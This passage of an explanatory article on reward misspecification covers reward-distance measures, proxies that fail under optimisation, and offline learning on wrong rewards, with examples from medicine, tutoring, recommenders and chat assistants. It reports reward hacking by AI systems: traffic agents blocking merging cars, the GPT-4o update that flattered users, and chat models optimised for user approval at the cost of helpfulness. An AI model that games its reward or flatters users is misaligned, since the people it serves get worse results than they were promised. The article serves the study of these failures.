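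Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how fast a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy at ranking pairs of answers, a reward model with the first level can lead to much slower improvement than one with the second. The slower model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the initial policy tends to produce. For example, a model that scores a bad, a fair and a good answer 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 ranks them perfectly, but the scores differ too little for the policy to improve quickly.

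### Rewards that rank policies the same way

A large error can also be harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the policy's choices, and neither does potential shaping, which was discussed above for both test scores and doctors' choices. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step is a special case of this only if the process never ends. When episodes have different lengths, the constant changes the incentive to lengthen or shorten them. The early-warning reward for sepsis favoured early deaths for this reason.

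*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and a third kind of change. The third kind changes the reward for each possible result of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. If a treatment works half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for both.

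Using an ordinary bonus instead of shaping can change the learned policy. Suppose the only true reward is 1 for discharging a patient from intensive care, and the designers add 0.05 for every hour of stable blood pressure. With $\gamma=0.99$, keeping a stable patient in the unit forever gives a return of $0.05/0.01=5$, so the learned policy never discharges her. If the designers instead use shaping, with $\Phi=1$ for a stable patient and 0 otherwise, the added reward is 0.99 for becoming stable, $-0.01$ for each further stable hour, and $-1$ for leaving. Once she is stable, discharging her gives a return of $1-1=0$ and keeping her forever gives $-1$, so the policy discharges her.

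*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses in general the mistake of rewarding a means as if it were an end. In its main example, an agent can stay at an intermediate goal and earn, on average, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the final goal. After reaching the final goal, the agent must wait a very long time for another chance, so an agent that maximises average reward stays at the intermediate goal.

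### Measuring the distance between rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a bad way to judge how differently they will make an agent behave. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward and a hundred times that reward are far apart by this measure but lead to the same choices. They also note that a tiny reward and its negative lead to opposite choices, even though the difference between them is small.

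*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two rewards. EPIC first removes the effect of shaping from both rewards, then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between what is left. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. With one situation, removing the shaping means subtracting the average reward. The table compares three inferred rewards with a true one, weighting the three treatments equally.

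| | True | Scaled | B and C swapped | A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Treatment C | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True loss per step from the apparent best treatment | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rewards are equally far from the true one, but only one of them leads to the wrong treatment. The distance is still informative about the other, because a hospital using that reward would choose C instead of B if treatment A ran out, and lose a point. Learners rarely find the best policy, so mistakes further down the ranking matter too.

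EPIC draws situations independently and compares rewards on the combinations, including impossible ones, such as a patient who is in a coma at noon and walks home at four. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that there is no reason to expect a learned reward to be accurate on changes that never occur, and proposes a measure that accounts for how situations follow one another. STARC also accounts for this, and removes all three harmless differences before measuring the distance. In the table, STARC would give the same results as EPIC, apart from a constant factor, if it standardised the rewards with a policy that picks treatments at random.

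STARC's main advantage is theoretical. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and that a large distance means some optimisation would lose a lot. They also show that EPIC provides neither guarantee under their definition of loss, which covers every pair of policies and not just the best ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

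All these measures require the true reward, so a researcher can use them to test a method in a simulator, as the tutoring group could have done with its GridWorld, but not to check a reward inferred from patients' records.

### When the reward leaves something out

People value many things, and a reward usually contains only the few that someone could measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an algorithm keeps optimising such an incomplete reward. In their example, a recommender affects four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, and the system starts with high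 diversity and well-being.

The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and no quantity below 0.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Inferred reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because the two rewarded quantities were scarce. After the second row it does harm, and the last step adds 0.14 points of reward but loses 2 points of diversity and well-being. A company that stopped its trial at the second row would have seen the reward and the true value rise together, and might conclude that optimising the same reward further would help even more.

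Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted quantity ends at its lowest possible level. They also prove that if an omitted quantity can fall far enough, optimising any fixed reward that leaves it out eventually pushes the true value below any given level. This second result requires that no quantity can make up for unlimited losses in another, which usually holds when each extra unit is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the one before. In the table, the harm is limited because nothing can fall below 0. Many real quantities also have a lower limit, but reaching it can still do serious harm, such as a patient's death.

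One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything the reward omits, but this requires a way to recognise those things. Another is to revise the reward as conditions change, so that it always includes the quantities where a small improvement adds the most true value per unit of resources. In the first row, these are revenue and engagement quality, at $1/(2\times1)=0.5$ each, compared with $1/(2\times7)\approx0.07$ for the other two. By the second row, all four are equal, and the designers should stop. The guarantee for this second remedy requires the system to waste nothing and to change slowly enough for people to react. It also requires people to know how much each quantity matters, and a log that never recorded well-being can't be used to learn how much well-being matters.

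### Proxies that fail under optimisation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. With five of these rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway, but larger ones learned to stop the merging cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

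Measuring the wrong quantity caused a drop in three of four cases, while putting the wrong weights on the right quantities caused a drop in only one of four. Nine hand-picked rewards are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that choosing what to measure deserves at least as much care as choosing the weights. Much of the effort on sepsis and social media rewards has gone into choosing weights.

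Reward and goal were positively correlated in most of the simulations, even where training on the reward did harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains how this can happen. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that a base policy produces, which for a log is the behaviour policy. Optimising the proxy leads to other situations, where the correlation may break down. The paper calls the result reward hacking if the new policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

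They also prove a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_0)}{\sigma_r}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_{\hat r}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, subtracting 1, and averaging over what the new policy does.

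In the three-drug example, $\rho$ is 0.95. Always giving the standard drug doubles its share, so $\chi^2=1$. The inferred reward rises by 0.98 standard deviations and, by the formula, the true reward rises by at least 0.71. Always giving the rare drug raises the inferred reward by 4.9 standard deviations, but $\chi^2=999$, so the true reward could fall by up to 5.1, and it actually falls by 4.9. A learner that maximises the right-hand side of the formula therefore chooses the standard drug, although the rare drug has the higher inferred reward.

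Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in five environments. The usual penalty for chat models compares only the actions that the new and old policies choose, while theirs also compares the situations the policies get into. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat model | Small maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
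| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the one it started from. Comparing actions is not enough in the glucose task, because a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the base policy, but over a day the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. For the chat model, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so only the formula for the penalty differs.

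The results in the table are for the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers could find only because they had the true reward. The theory recommends a strength, but the recommended value depends on the correlation with the true reward, which a hospital or platform would have to guess.

The glucose simulation also shows that whether a reward is flawed depends on the chosen goal. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true reward and a reward that emphasises the cost of insulin as the flawed proxy. Pan and colleagues instead treat the expected cost to a poorer patient, including emergency visits, as the true reward and a measure of health risk as the flawed proxy.

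### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline learning, a badly wrong reward often doesn't produce a bad policy, contrary to what the discussion above suggests. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard sets of logged data with zeros, random numbers or their own negatives. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In one task, a simulated hopping robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward.

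*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reported results for agents trained with every reward set to zero or to the average reward in the data. The agents did well without any reward information when the data came only from experts, but did much worse on a maze task with randomly placed goals.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of how offline algorithms work and how people collect data. Most offline algorithms are pessimistic: they assume that anything with little data is bad. A common version, described in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses an uncertainty penalty like the one Xu and colleagues apply to step rewards. Suppose 70 of 100 patients recovered on one treatment and 2 of 2 on another. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ patients, the scores are $0.70-0.10=0.60$ and $1-0.71=0.29$, so the algorithm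 prefers the well-tested treatment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic learner therefore needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match, while a learner without pessimism needs good data on every alternative.

The rest of the effect comes from the data, because the recording stops when the robot falls and a pessimistic algorithm assumes low rewards for whatever comes next. If every recorded step has a reward of 0 and the algorithm assumes $-1$ for every step after the record ends, then with $\gamma=0.99$ a run that ends in a fall after 100 steps has a discounted return of $-36.6$, while a run of 1,000 steps has a return of almost 0. The agent therefore learns to stay upright, although the recorded rewards do not penalise falling. It still learns this if each recorded step has a reward of $-0.5$, because the short run then has a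 return of $-68$ and the long one $-50$.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner searches for the policy with the highest recorded reward among those that stay within the data in the long run. If all such policies are good, the recorded reward hardly matters. They call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data meet this condition.

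### When the protection fails

The same experiments include many failures. Two of the hopping and walking data sets came from a mixture of policies and showed several ways to avoid falling, some of them slow. On these data, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true one. For a running robot whose recordings all lasted 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly managed at best to imitate the data. Results also depended on the algorithm. CQL, which the North Carolina group used for its tutor, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking robot.

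Broad data is usually an advantage because it contains better actions to learn from, but Li and colleagues' results show that it can be a disadvantage when the reward is poor. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found the same trade-off in factory scheduling. Learning from random schedules beat learning from good ones when the reward matched the goal of finishing early, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers removed that match.

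A larger log can also remove the protection. In a log of 1,000 decisions, the rare drug appears once, so a pessimistic learner with the penalty above scores it $1-1=0$ and gives the standard drug instead. In a log of 10,000 decisions, the rare drug appears 10 times and scores $1-0.32=0.68$, while the standard drug scores 0.59, so the learner gives the rare drug. The penalty shrinks because more data reduces chance error, but the inferred reward is just as wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty doesn't shrink, because it depends on the drug's share of the decisions rather than the number of times it appears.

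The effect of a wrong reward also depends on how the algorithm treats the end of a task. For the hopping and walking robots, Li and colleagues removed the records of the fall itself before training on wrong rewards. If the algorithm had instead treated a fall as the end of the task, worth 0 from then on, a run with a reward of $-0.5$ per step would have been worth $-32$ if the robot fell early and $-50$ if it stayed up, so falling early would have scored higher. Sepsis researchers normally treat death as the end of the task, so a pessimistic algorithm would not by itself correct a reward that favours dying early.

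Work since 2025 supports a limited version of the claim. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) simulated patients' labelling errors by reversing some of the labels. Control became clearly worse only when every label was reversed, a result the paper tentatively attributes to pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found simple placeholder rewards sufficient in easy traffic scenes, but not when obstacles hid the pedestrians. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) separates the loss due to limited data from the loss due to an uncertain reward, and concludes that scarce labels should ideally go to situations the truly best policy would visit.

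*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more pessimistically on logged data were more prone to reward hacking when they later learned from new attempts. Chat assistants usually learn from newly written answers, so during training their answers can move away from those in the logged data. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users used this kind of training, so the offline results offer little reassurance about it.

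According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training one Qwen language model with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer test. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the older test. Given 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. The question is still open, and other proposed explanations are a side effect of the training algorithm and the strength of the original model.

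A good policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward was right. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does this, reporting results with all rewards set to zero. The control is easy to run and would suit the sepsis data. If a policy trained on zeros agreed with survivors' treatment as closely as one trained on a carefully designed reward, the agreement would not be evidence for the design.

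### How this applies to records of people

The strongest form of the protection requires records in which good behaviour lasts longer than bad behaviour. Hospital records don't have this pattern, because patients leave intensive care both when they recover and when they die. The North Carolina probability tutor's sessions don't have it either, because they all contain ten decisions. Most of those decisions were random, so a learned policy that stays within the data can still teach badly.

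Doctors' records offer weaker protection against errors in the reward. Doctors rarely do anything absurd, so a policy that stays close to their decisions will probably avoid disasters whatever its reward. But such a policy mostly imitates the doctors, and any improvement on their decisions has to come from the reward. The reward does change the policy learned from these records. Lu and colleagues obtained different doses from different rewards, and in *medR* a policy trained only on mortality agreed less than the alternatives with the treatment survivors had received.

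The table compares the six cases. Only the classroom trials measured the goal itself, by testing what students had learned.

| Case | What was recorded | What was inferred | Assumption about people | Observed effect on the policy | Tested on real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring software | Problems, tutor's actions, two test scores | A reward for each step | Progress is a sum of steps, and similar students benefit alike | The logic tutor trained on inferred rewards did not beat random choice overall | Yes, in classrooms |
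| Sepsis treatment | Vital signs, laboratory values, doses, survival, discharge summaries | A weighted sum of measurements, or a score for the whole stay | Designers can tell which changes help patients and how to weigh them | Recommended doses changed with the reward; one rule advised vasopressin for 87% of patients, against 31% in practice | No, only on past records |
| Clinicians' and students' choices | Decisions in each situation, and students' test scores | Goals, or a policy that reflects them | People mostly choose what serves their goals, and those with good results choose well | Students under the learned policy had the highest average scores, but no comparison of all three groups was significant | Students yes, clinicians' patients no |
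| Recommender systems | Clicks, replies, viewing time | A weighted sum of reactions | People engage with what they want | Twitter's feed became angrier, and users liked its political posts less than those in a chronological feed | Yes, on live platforms |
| Decoded reactions | Clicks, likes, skips, dislikes | Whether the user was satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied | Each user's reactions follow her satisfaction in a regular way | 30% fewer dislikes than with a reward for clicks alone | Yes, on a Microsoft service, though without measuring satisfaction directly |
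| Chat assistants | Thumbs, hearts, follow-up messages | A prediction of users' approval | Approval means that the answer helped | Up to 28% more hearts, with lower helpfulness scores and more goodbyes | Yes, with users of Meta AI |
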